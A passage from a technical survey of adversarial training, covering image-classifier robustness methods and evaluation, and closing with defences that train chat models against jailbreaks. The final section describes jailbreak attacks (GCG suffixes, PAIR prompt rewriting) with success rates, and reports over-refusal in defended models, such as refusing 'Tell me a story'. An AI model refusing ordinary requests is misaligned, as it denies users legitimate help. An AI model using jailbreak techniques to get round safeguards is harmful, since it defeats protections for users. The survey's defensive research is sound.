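| FGSM | One step from the image | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM-RS | Random start | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 32 min |
| Free | Repeated batches, shared gradients | 44.3 ± 0.2% | 33 min |
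| N-FGSM | Noise from a wider range than the ball | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | Penalty on misaligned gradients | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 94 min |
| LIET | Removes information about the label | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 43 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | Several steps | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 117 min |

The best single-step methods come within a point of PGD training and take less than half the time. But FGSM's low figure and FGSM-RS's wide spread suggest a problem that averages can hide.

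### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD while still resisting the attack it trains on. In one run of plain FGSM training in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. All three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Benchmarks that keep the best validation checkpoint therefore report results for a network from before the collapse, which probably explains why FGSM still has 37% in the table.

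The cause is curvature of the loss inside the ball. FGSM's step would be optimal if the loss were linear there. Suppose that along FGSM's direction the margin is 1 at the image, −1 halfway to the edge of the ball, and 1 again at the edge. FGSM jumps to the edge, where the point is correctly classified, so the weight update doesn't correct the misclassified points halfway. PGD takes shorter steps and finds them. Training can therefore reduce the loss on FGSM examples by making the loss more curved, which is easier than removing the misclassified points.

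Pan's measurements fit this account. Over 100 batches, the cosine similarity between FGSM's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. GradAlign is designed to prevent the bending directly, by penalising any difference in direction between the gradients at x and at a random nearby point. If the loss were linear in the ball, the two gradients would point the same way. The penalty works, but computing it takes most of the time that a single-step attack saves.

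FGSM uses the true label to choose the perturbation's direction, so the network can also learn to read the label from the perturbation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares this to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular prediction, and attributes it to the narrow range of directions that a single step can take. The FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues showed the same symptom, classifying FGSM images more accurately than unchanged ones.

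The training loss shows almost no sign of the collapse. Pan interpolated linearly between the averaged weights and the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its value. The supremum-based loss would presumably have risen sharply along the same line, but single-step training never computes it.

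### Recent remedies for single-step training

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the single-step attack and change the loss. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores and its curvature is never more than 1/2, so for any perturbed image x′

−ln p_y(x′) ≤ −ln p_y(x) + (p(x) − e_y)·(f(x′) − f(x)) + ¼‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where e_y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Training minimises the right side. Its last term is the penalty from adversarial logit pairing. For the image used earlier, with probabilities (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) at x and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) at x′, the bound is 0.22 + 0.28 + 0.42 = 0.92 if the scores are the logarithms of the probabilities. The cross-entropy at x′ is 0.69.

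On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the new loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.2% to 47.0% for N-FGSM, from 45.8% to 47.3% for GradAlign and from 48.3% to 49.9% for PGD training. N-FGSM took 0.70 hours with the new loss and 0.58 without it, compared with 2.34 for PGD training. But accuracy fell from 43.3% to 38.5% for FGSM-RS. You and Lee suggest that the loss smooths the network around perturbations that were already misleading. The drop could also be chance, since FGSM-RS varies by about five points between runs in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Either way, the bound limits the loss only at the x′ that the attack found, so it doesn't account for a dip in the margin that FGSM misses.

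A second remedy gives each image its own radius. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, sorted each batch by the network's confidence in the true class and doubled the radius for one quarter of the images at a time. Training did not collapse when the highest-confidence images got the larger radius, but it tended to collapse when the lowest-confidence images did, most of which were misclassified. Their method uses a radius of about 4/255 for the few lowest-confidence images in a batch, 12/255 for the few highest-confidence images and 8/255 for the rest. It also softens the labels and, when the network misclassifies an attacked image, lowers the target for the most probable wrong class.

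The method had 60.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD, four points more than TDAT, the earlier method it builds on. Under AutoAttack, the two were nearly equal, at 48.08% and 48.06%. Auto-PGD, which takes better steps, only reduced the new method's accuracy to 59.5%, so better steps alone do not explain the drop under AutoAttack. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which targets the margin, reduced it to 49.9%. The apparent gain over TDAT is therefore mostly resistance to one kind of attack loss. The method avoided a collapse in robustness, since its final checkpoint was nearly as robust as its best one.

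Pan's own remedy is to replace the weights with their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than eight points below its best value. Training can go back to the averaged weights because they kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD while the current weights collapsed. Healthy runs never dropped more than 6.5 points, and every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, the reset came an epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run ended at 7.9%.

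Pan combined this rule with a loss that keeps the scores on clean and attacked images close together. Two of four runs collapsed without the rule, and none did with it. The average scored 50.45% under AutoAttack, matching PGD training with averaged weights in about half the time. But the rule triggered a reset in only one of the four runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. Pan calculates that the true collapse rate with the rule could still be as high as 53%. The rule also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually collapses too. It never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, so the good results there come from the loss.

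### Gradient masking

After the collapse in Pan's FGSM run, robust accuracy measured with a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%. This is gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples that exist. The gradients may be zero, as in the CIFAR-10 network whose large scores disabled PGD, or they may change direction at every step.

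Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because a fixed PGD test is easy to mask and hard to set up well. Its result depends on the step size, the loss and the number of restarts, and a researcher testing a new defence chooses all three. AutoAttack has no settings to tune and combines four attacks:

- **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy**, with 100 steps and no restarts.
- **Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss**, a rescaled margin, with 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
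- **Targeted FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the decision boundary, again for nine classes.
- **Square Attack**, which uses no gradients. It changes random square patches, keeps the changes that help, and may query the network 5,000 times.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 of 100 steps, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. The steps start large to explore the ball and shrink to refine the result. Square Attack is the most useful of the four for detecting gradient masking because it doesn't use gradients.

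Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. A network that resists it may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for that network.

### TRADES runs that only look robust

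Standard training methods can produce gradient masking by accident. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* compares two ResNet-18 networks trained with TRADES on CIFAR-100, using β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. The two networks differ only in their random seed.

| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 24.4% | 28.7% |
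| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Selecting networks by PGD accuracy would favor the unstable one, which is half as robust. Square Attack reveals the weakness because it lowers that network's accuracy far more than PGD does, even though it uses no gradients.

The study counted a run as unstable if PGD accuracy exceeded Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points, and trained ten networks for most settings. On CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs was:

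| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, reducing the learning rate to 0.01 removed the instability. More classes made it worse, since at β = 1 and a batch size of 256, one of six CIFAR-10 runs was unstable, compared with all ten CIFAR-100 runs. These experiments kept the learning rate constant, but lowering it during training didn't help at β = 1, where three CIFAR-100 networks averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. The instability is rare at the usual β = 6.

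The likely mechanism resembles catastrophic overfitting, even though TRADES uses a ten-step attack. Training can lower the KL term by making the gradients useless to the attack instead of making the predictions stable. In the unstable run, accuracy on attacked training images rose above accuracy on clean ones for some epochs, and the KL term's gradient spiked while the accuracy term's gradient stayed steady.

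To detect this during training, the study uses the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If g is the gradient of the loss at the attack's end point x′, then

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g.

This is how much further the loss could rise inside the ball if it were linear around x′. With g = (2, −1) and ε = 0.3, an attack that has moved the image by (0.3, −0.3) has a FOSC of zero. One that has moved it by (0.3, 0.3) has a FOSC of 0.6, because the second coordinate moved in the wrong direction. A second measure, the average cosine similarity between the gradient signs at different steps, falls when the attack keeps changing direction. In the unstable run, both measures changed sharply in the same epoch, while PGD accuracy barely changed. FOSC is also close to zero when the gradients vanish, so it detects a rugged loss surface but not a flat one.

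Some unstable runs recovered on their own after an unusually large weight update, and the proposed fix imitates this. When FOSC exceeds a threshold, training discards that checkpoint and adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. With the same seeds, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs, and the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack shrank from 14.7 points to 4.5. AWP did not solve the problem. A larger β or a larger batch often prevents it and requires only a hyperparameter change.

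### Checking a claimed robust accuracy

These cases suggest a short procedure for anyone who reads or reports such a figure:

1. Confirm the norm, the radius and the training data, and that the researchers chose the checkpoint on held-out images, not on the test set.
2. Run all of AutoAttack on the full test set and compare the result with PGD. For PGD training and regular TRADES runs, the gap is about four or five points. A gap above eight or ten calls for an explanation.
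3. Look at Square Attack separately. If it beats PGD, the gradients are misleading.
4. Count how many gradient entries are exactly zero. If there are many, divide the scores by a constant and attack again.
5. Raise the radius to 0.5 under the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker can then turn every image the same grey, so true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%. A higher figure means that the attack is failing.
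6. Train several networks with different seeds and report each one. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a method called ELLE averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.3, which fits two runs near 47% and one near 3%.
7. For an unusual defence, design an attack against it. RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved next to the AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes, and the lower number is the one to compare.

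## The accuracy cost of robustness, and the effect of more data and larger models

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues had 95.2% natural accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. One explanation is that accuracy and robustness conflict in the data, so no classifier can be both robust and as accurate as an ordinary network. Another is that such classifiers exist, but finding one takes more data or a better training method.

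### A conflict in the data

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a two-class problem in which high accuracy rules out robustness. The first feature equals the label y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. But an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift the mean to −0.03y, and the sign is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The first feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

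Tsipras and colleagues proved that if ε is at least 2η, a classifier with a natural error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). At p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% natural accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. After the attack, a positive example with a first feature of 1 looks like an unattacked negative example whose first feature is wrong. No classifier can get both right, and the first kind is 19 times as common as the second.

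More data can't remove this conflict, but the conflict arises only if the attack is strong enough to reverse the weak features. Similarly, the alternating-interval example for TRADES requires an attack that can reach the other class. Tsipras and colleagues add that adversarial training could reduce accuracy even where a perfect robust classifier exists, if ordinary networks get their accuracy from features that an attacker can reverse.

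Unequal class sizes can also make accuracy and robustness conflict. Dobriban and colleagues proved that for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same spherical spread, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust under ℓ2 attacks, but that the two classifiers differ when one class is more common. Suppose the classes have means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, and 80% of the examples are positive. The most accurate classifier predicts positive for inputs above −0.69. At ε = 0.5, the most robust one predicts positive for inputs above −1.39, which lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6% but raises the natural error from 11.2% to 13.7%. CIFAR-10 has equal class sizes, so imbalance doesn't explain the loss of accuracy there.

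### Too few training examples

Raghunathan and colleagues showed how a cost can arise even when the data contain no conflict. They analysed noiseless linear regression, where the true weights have no natural or robust error. If the data don't determine the weights, the learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits. Fitting additional points can then make its predictions worse, even if those points have correct labels.

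Suppose the first two true weights of a linear model are 1 and 0, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The minimum-norm fit sets both of these weights to 0. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct label forces them to sum to 1, so the minimum-norm fit makes each 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. If the features are independent with mean zero, and the first two have variances 1 and 9, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.5. With enough data to determine all the weights, adding the input no longer increases the error.

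Unlabelled data can help in the meantime. In robust self-training, one first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled ones, and then runs adversarial training on both sets. For the linear problem with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the natural error is never higher than the ordinary classifier's and that the robust error equals the natural error. They then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network and 500,000 unlabelled photographs:

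| Training | Unlabelled images | Natural accuracy | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency only | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training, PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

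Both accuracies rise by several points for both losses. The PGD baseline matches the published figures for Mądry and colleagues' network, so newer training settings may account for some of that gain. "Robust consistency" uses the unlabelled images only to make predictions stable, without guessing their labels, and improves little on TRADES. Extra images therefore seem to help mainly when they are also labelled with the ordinary classifier's guesses.

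Robust training doesn't always reduce accuracy. When the attacker could rotate and shift images instead of changing their pixel values, training on the worst of ten random transformations raised natural accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### Shortcomings of the training method

CIFAR-10 images from different classes are much more than 2ε apart, the same kind of separation that makes convex losses consistent. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods. Their PGD-trained network classified 99.8% of the training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 after ordinary training. Under a ten-step attack, the PGD-trained network's gap was 50 points.

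They tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off random units during training. For TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, dropout raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and left natural accuracy almost unchanged. With β = 3 on SVHN, it raised accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4% and natural accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% natural accuracy on SVHN. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, dropout improved natural accuracy but not robustness. The benefits of dropout may overlap with those of early stopping, since both counter overfitting.

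The RAAT experiments also suggest that the training method contributes to the accuracy cost. Wang and colleagues found that using weaker perturbations on images near the decision boundary improves natural accuracy and hardly affects robust accuracy. Stronger perturbations on those images had evidently reduced accuracy with little gain in robustness.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

If accuracy and robustness conflict in the data itself, the drop in accuracy would persist with unlimited examples and any training method. If the cause is too few examples, the drop should shrink as the dataset grows, even with the same loss function. If the cause is a faulty training method, a better method should fix the drop without more data.

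Early results on dataset size seemed to conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved natural accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it once there were more. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in natural accuracy shrank as the labelled set grew. They cite an analysis by Min and colleagues that could reconcile the two findings. In that analysis, when the attacker is weak, the drop first grows with the number of examples and then shrinks to zero.

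Results from the largest training runs support the data explanation. A 2024 network trained with TRADES on 300 million generated images is far more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network and has higher natural accuracy, at 93.7% compared with 87.3%. Most of the original loss of accuracy at 8/255 was therefore avoidable. The size of the remaining loss is uncertain without an ordinary network trained on the same images for comparison. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of data. It measures robustness with certified lower bounds instead of attacks, so weak attacks can't explain its result.

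The separation argument is weaker than it looks. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem with d = 10,000 features, two examples from opposite classes are almost always more than 4 apart under the ℓ∞ norm, while 2ε is only 0.12. A dataset from this problem would easily pass the separation test, even though no accurate classifier is robust. Yang and colleagues correctly reply that the distribution itself is not separated, because normal distributions are unbounded, but a finite sample with this many features can't show that lack of separation.

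### How low the adversarial loss could go

One can also compute how much of a trained network's loss is unavoidable on a given dataset. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, did this for two classes. They build a graph with one vertex per example and an edge between any two examples from different classes whose balls overlap. Let q_v be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to example v's true class anywhere in its ball. If u and v share a point, their classes' probabilities there sum to 1, so q_u + q_v can't exceed 1. The lowest possible loss is

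min over q of −Σ p_v ln q_v, subject to 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1, and q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every edge,

where p_v is the share of the data at v. Some classifier attains every q that meets these limits, so the bound is exact.

For example, suppose the ball of one positive example overlaps the balls of two negative ones, and all three are equally common. The best classifier gives the positive class a probability of 1/3 and the negative class 2/3, for an average loss of 0.64. Finding the best classifier for a real dataset requires a solver, but the problem is convex. Bhagoji and colleagues solved it for 5,000 images per class by solving a series of maximum-flow problems, which was up to 3,000 times as fast as using a general-purpose solver.

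For one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the bound stays at zero up to an ℓ2 radius of about 4, eight times the usual 0.5. At a radius of 1, PGD training and TRADES both reduced the loss on attacked training images to zero. On test images the loss was about 1, worse than the 0.69 a classifier gets by always giving each class a probability of one half. The network fitted its training set, so neither optimisation nor network capacity was the obstacle.

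Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, shows the opposite pattern at a radius of 5. The bound is 0.401, and a ResNet-18 had a loss of 0.451 on both training and test images. It generalised well but didn't reach the optimum, so the limit was optimisation or capacity. Training on softened labels derived from the optimal classifier reduced the training loss to 0.419, and a ResNet-101 with ordinary labels reached 0.422.

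A ResNet-50 had a measured loss of 0.387, which is below the bound. No classifier can have a worst-case loss that low, so AutoAttack must have missed some stronger perturbations. The other measured losses may be too low for the same reason, in which case the true gaps are larger.

The bounds apply only to the images in the dataset, so a bound of zero on CIFAR-10 rules out unavoidable error on the training set but not on new images. In tests with 100-dimensional Gaussian classes, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the bound computed from a sample could be zero when the true minimum was not, and that the difference grew with the number of dimensions.

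### Unlabelled photographs, generated images and larger networks

The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as researchers added data. In a name such as WRN-70-16, the first number is the network's depth and the second is its width factor.

| Data added to CIFAR-10 | Network | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-28-10 | 55.2% |
| None | WRN-70-16 | 57.1% |
| 500,000 unlabelled photographs | WRN-28-10 | 59.5% |
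| Extra photographs, with adversarial weight perturbation | WRN-28-10 | 60.0% |
| 100 million generated images | PreActResNet-18 | 58.6% |
| 100 million generated images | WRN-70-16 | 66.1% |
| 50 million images from a better generator | WRN-70-16 | 70.7% |
| 300 million generated images | WRN-94-16 | 73.7% |

The first two rows are the tuned TRADES networks from the H-consistency comparisons. An older copy of the RobustBench table lists the PreActResNet-18 and the networks trained on photographs, and CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* gives the 66.1% figure. The results in the last two rows used diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step.

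Accuracy across the three WRN-70-16 entries rises from 57.1% to 70.7% as the extra data improve. The step from 66.1% to 70.7% came with half as many generated images, so their quality matters as well as their number, though other settings may also have changed. Network size has a larger effect when data are plentiful. Without extra data, moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 adds only two points. With 100 million generated images, the small PreActResNet-18 is more robust than the WRN-70-16 trained without them. Moving from PreActResNet-18 to WRN-70-16 with those images adds another 7.5 points, though this is a bigger increase in size than in the first comparison.

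### Scaling laws

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* fitted formulas that predict the adversarial loss from the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. Its experiments used eight wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters, 5 to 100 million images, and seven generator settings. The main formula is

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

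where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and L the TRADES loss at β = 5 (the β in the exponent is a separate, fitted number). B and E depend on image quality, which the study measures by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images. As N and D grow, the loss approaches E. Better images lower this floor, to between 0.48 and 0.52 for a hypothetical perfect generator.

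Training these networks takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with 6 × N × D for a language model. When the generated training images are good, the best use of more computation is to increase the sizes of the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With 100 times the computation, the fitted optimum is a network about nine times as large and eleven times as many images.

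By this standard, the previous record network was too large for its compute budget. With the same computation, a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% under AutoAttack, while the older network reached 70.7% with 267 million. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%, so the method needs the original photographs only to train the generator. The 73.7% record took more than 10²¹ operations.

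The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many as the record run used, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of 2024. This prediction extrapolates a long way from one family of networks and one training recipe. The plateau also depends partly on the choice of formula. A simpler power law with no floor on the loss, fitted to networks trained on images from one of the better generators, predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. For the same images, the formulas with a floor predict a minimum loss of 0.55 or 0.56, however much computation one uses.

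The study's human test supports a ceiling on robust accuracy. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the best network misclassified, and 727 were judged invalid because they no longer fit their label. In 39% of these, most of the human judges made the same wrong prediction as the network. If people classified all the other attacked test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

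Robustness and accuracy conflict on the invalid images, because a classifier can keep the original label "horse" only by giving it to an image that most people would call something else. At 8/255, this conflict affects about 7% of the test images under attacks on this one network, and it limits robust accuracy even with unlimited data.

### The leading entries and their losses

In spring 2026, the top three entries for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench all came from networks trained in that scaling study:

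| Entry | Training loss | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | TRADES, β = 5 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | TRADES, β = 5 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WRN-82-8 | TRADES, β = 5 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |

MeanSparse is an operator, added after training, that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points, but an attack that replaced the operator with an approximation when computing gradients reduced accuracy below that of the original network. On CIFAR-100, the leading network on RobustBench had 42.66% robust accuracy after training on 50 million generated images, compared with about 31% for the best network without extra data in the H-consistency comparisons. Adding MeanSparse to the leading network also raised its accuracy under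 AutoAttack, to 44.8%, but lowered its accuracy under the strongest known attack to 42.3%.

The record on CIFAR-10 therefore uses TRADES, a loss from 2019. Data, computation and better settings raised its robust accuracy from about 57% to 73.7%. In comparisons on the same data, replacing TRADES with a newer loss has usually changed AutoAttack accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The newer losses might also improve accuracy at the largest scale, but the scaling study tested only TRADES.

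Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reached 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without training on attacked images. Their network consists of coupled oscillators with random starting states. It first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trains on ordinary classification. They measured robust accuracy with a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, so the figure isn't comparable with those on the leaderboard. The network's natural accuracy is lower than that of large adversarially trained networks.

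### The region a network assigns to each class

Even the record network misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) attributes these errors to the size of the region of input space that a network confidently assigns to each class. If the region for "cat" fills most of the space, every picture of a dog is close to it.

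To sample a region, they start from random noise and raise the class's probability by gradient steps until it passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples spread over with the participation ratio,

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²,

where the λ_i are the variances along the samples' principal directions. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. Real CIFAR-10 images of one class have a ratio of about 10. For an ordinary network's region it is about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, and for the most robust networks it is about 250. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, and random images were farther from the regions with lower ratios.

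Samples from most networks look like noise, but a network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, for which the ratios were between 80 and 140. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become fully robust until their regions have about as few dimensions as human concepts.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measurement depends on fragility. If a network is fragile, a tiny change to the starting noise is enough to pass 90%. The samples are then still almost pure noise, which has a ratio close to 3,072 whatever the shape of the region. The fixed threshold is also a problem, because robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, so many ordinary photographs fall outside their regions. Multiplying all the scores by a constant above 1 would enlarge the regions without changing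 any predictions or the robust accuracy.

Robustness does not strictly require a small region of high confidence either. The distance-based classifier of Yang and colleagues assigns each input to the nearest class. If its scores were scaled up, it would label nearly every possible image, including noise, with high confidence, and it would still have no robust error on classes more than 2ε apart.

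## Adversarial training of language and vision-language models

Researchers now use the same min-max scheme to train chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The inner maximisation is much harder for text than for images because a prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker has to swap or add whole tokens and can't take a small step along a gradient. If the attack appends a suffix, the number of possible suffixes grows exponentially with the suffix's length.

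R2D2, an early method by Mazeika and colleagues, trains on suffixes found by a discrete search called GCG. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that each of these attacks takes 2,570 forward and backward passes, compared with 20 for the paper's own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT).

### A second substitution

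A language model's first layer turns each token into a vector, its embedding. CAT perturbs these vectors with projected gradient steps, as PGD training perturbs pixels. For a prompt with embeddings e₁, …, e_n, the perturbation set is

{ (e₁ + δ₁, …, e_n + δ_n) : ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i }.

Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 0.05 and 0.3 times the average length of an embedding, depending on the model.

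Adversarial training on images replaces the classification error with a surrogate loss. CAT does this too, and it also replaces the attacks people can type by a continuous set of embedding perturbations. Neither set contains the other, because almost no point in the perturbation ball is the embedding of a real text, and a suffix adds tokens, while a perturbation only moves the embeddings of existing tokens. So even solving the training problem exactly would not guarantee robustness to suffixes, and only experiments can show whether the robustness carries over.

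### The refusal term and the utility term

Each harmful training prompt x comes with a safe answer s, here always a short refusal, and a harmful answer h that the attacker wants. With the usual weights, CAT minimises

½ E_harmful[ −ln p(s | x + δ*) + ln p(h | x + δ*) ] + E_ordinary[ −ln p(y | x) ],

where δ* maximises p(h | x + δ) over the perturbation set. The first expectation is the refusal term. If the refusal has probability 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.4 at the perturbed prompt, the bracket is 1.61 − 0.92 = 0.69. At probabilities of 0.8 and 0.01 it is −4.38. It has no lower limit, because ln p(h) keeps falling as p(h) approaches zero, so Xhonneux and colleagues make both parts almost flat below a cutoff. Without cutoffs, models tended to stop answering harmless requests.

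The utility term is the ordinary training loss on helpful answers to unperturbed prompts. It penalizes a model that refuses everything, which would do very well on the refusal term. The natural-accuracy term in TRADES serves much the same purpose, since a constant classifier makes the robustness term zero. But TRADES computes both terms on the same images, which is why their sum bounds the robust error. CAT computes its two terms on different prompts, and a model can do well on both by refusing whatever is phrased like the harmful training prompts.

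R2D2 also has a utility term, yet Xhonneux and colleagues found this failure in an R2D2-trained model. The model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when they asked politely. They also proposed CAPO, which needs no utility data. CAPO trains the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities to differ from its value in the original model by a fixed amount, rather than by as much as possible.

### Does the robustness carry over to text?

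The table shows some of their results. GCG adds a computed suffix to the prompt, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the prompt. MT-Bench scores the quality of answers out of 10.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 6.74 | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 100% | 5.81 | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 7.28 | 75.0% | 87.5% |
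| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 99% | 5.51 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 42.5% | 5.74 | 0% | 60.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 97.5% | 8.14 | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 65% | 7.39 | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 90% | 7.53 | 0% | 0% |

Robustness to embedding perturbations transferred well to adversarial suffixes but unevenly to rewritten prompts. CAT did not change PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-Mini and lowered it only slightly on Mistral. The same kind of fine-tuning without perturbations changed GCG's success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, so the perturbations were essential. Each rate comes from only 40 harmful prompts, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

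Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed the correlation from only four models, all variants of Gemma.

R2D2's over-refusal looks less exceptional on another test. Of 5,700 ordinary exam questions asked in chat format, R2D2 refused 308, the Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

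In total, R2D2 training took about 700 times as many passes as CAT and 299 times as many as CAPO, partly because R2D2 attacked more prompts. For a single attack, the ratio is about 128.

A one-step version of CAPO reduced GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 percentage points, slightly more than the ten-step version did. The experiment showed no sign of catastrophic overfitting, but it used only one model and one attack.

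### Perturbing hidden layers

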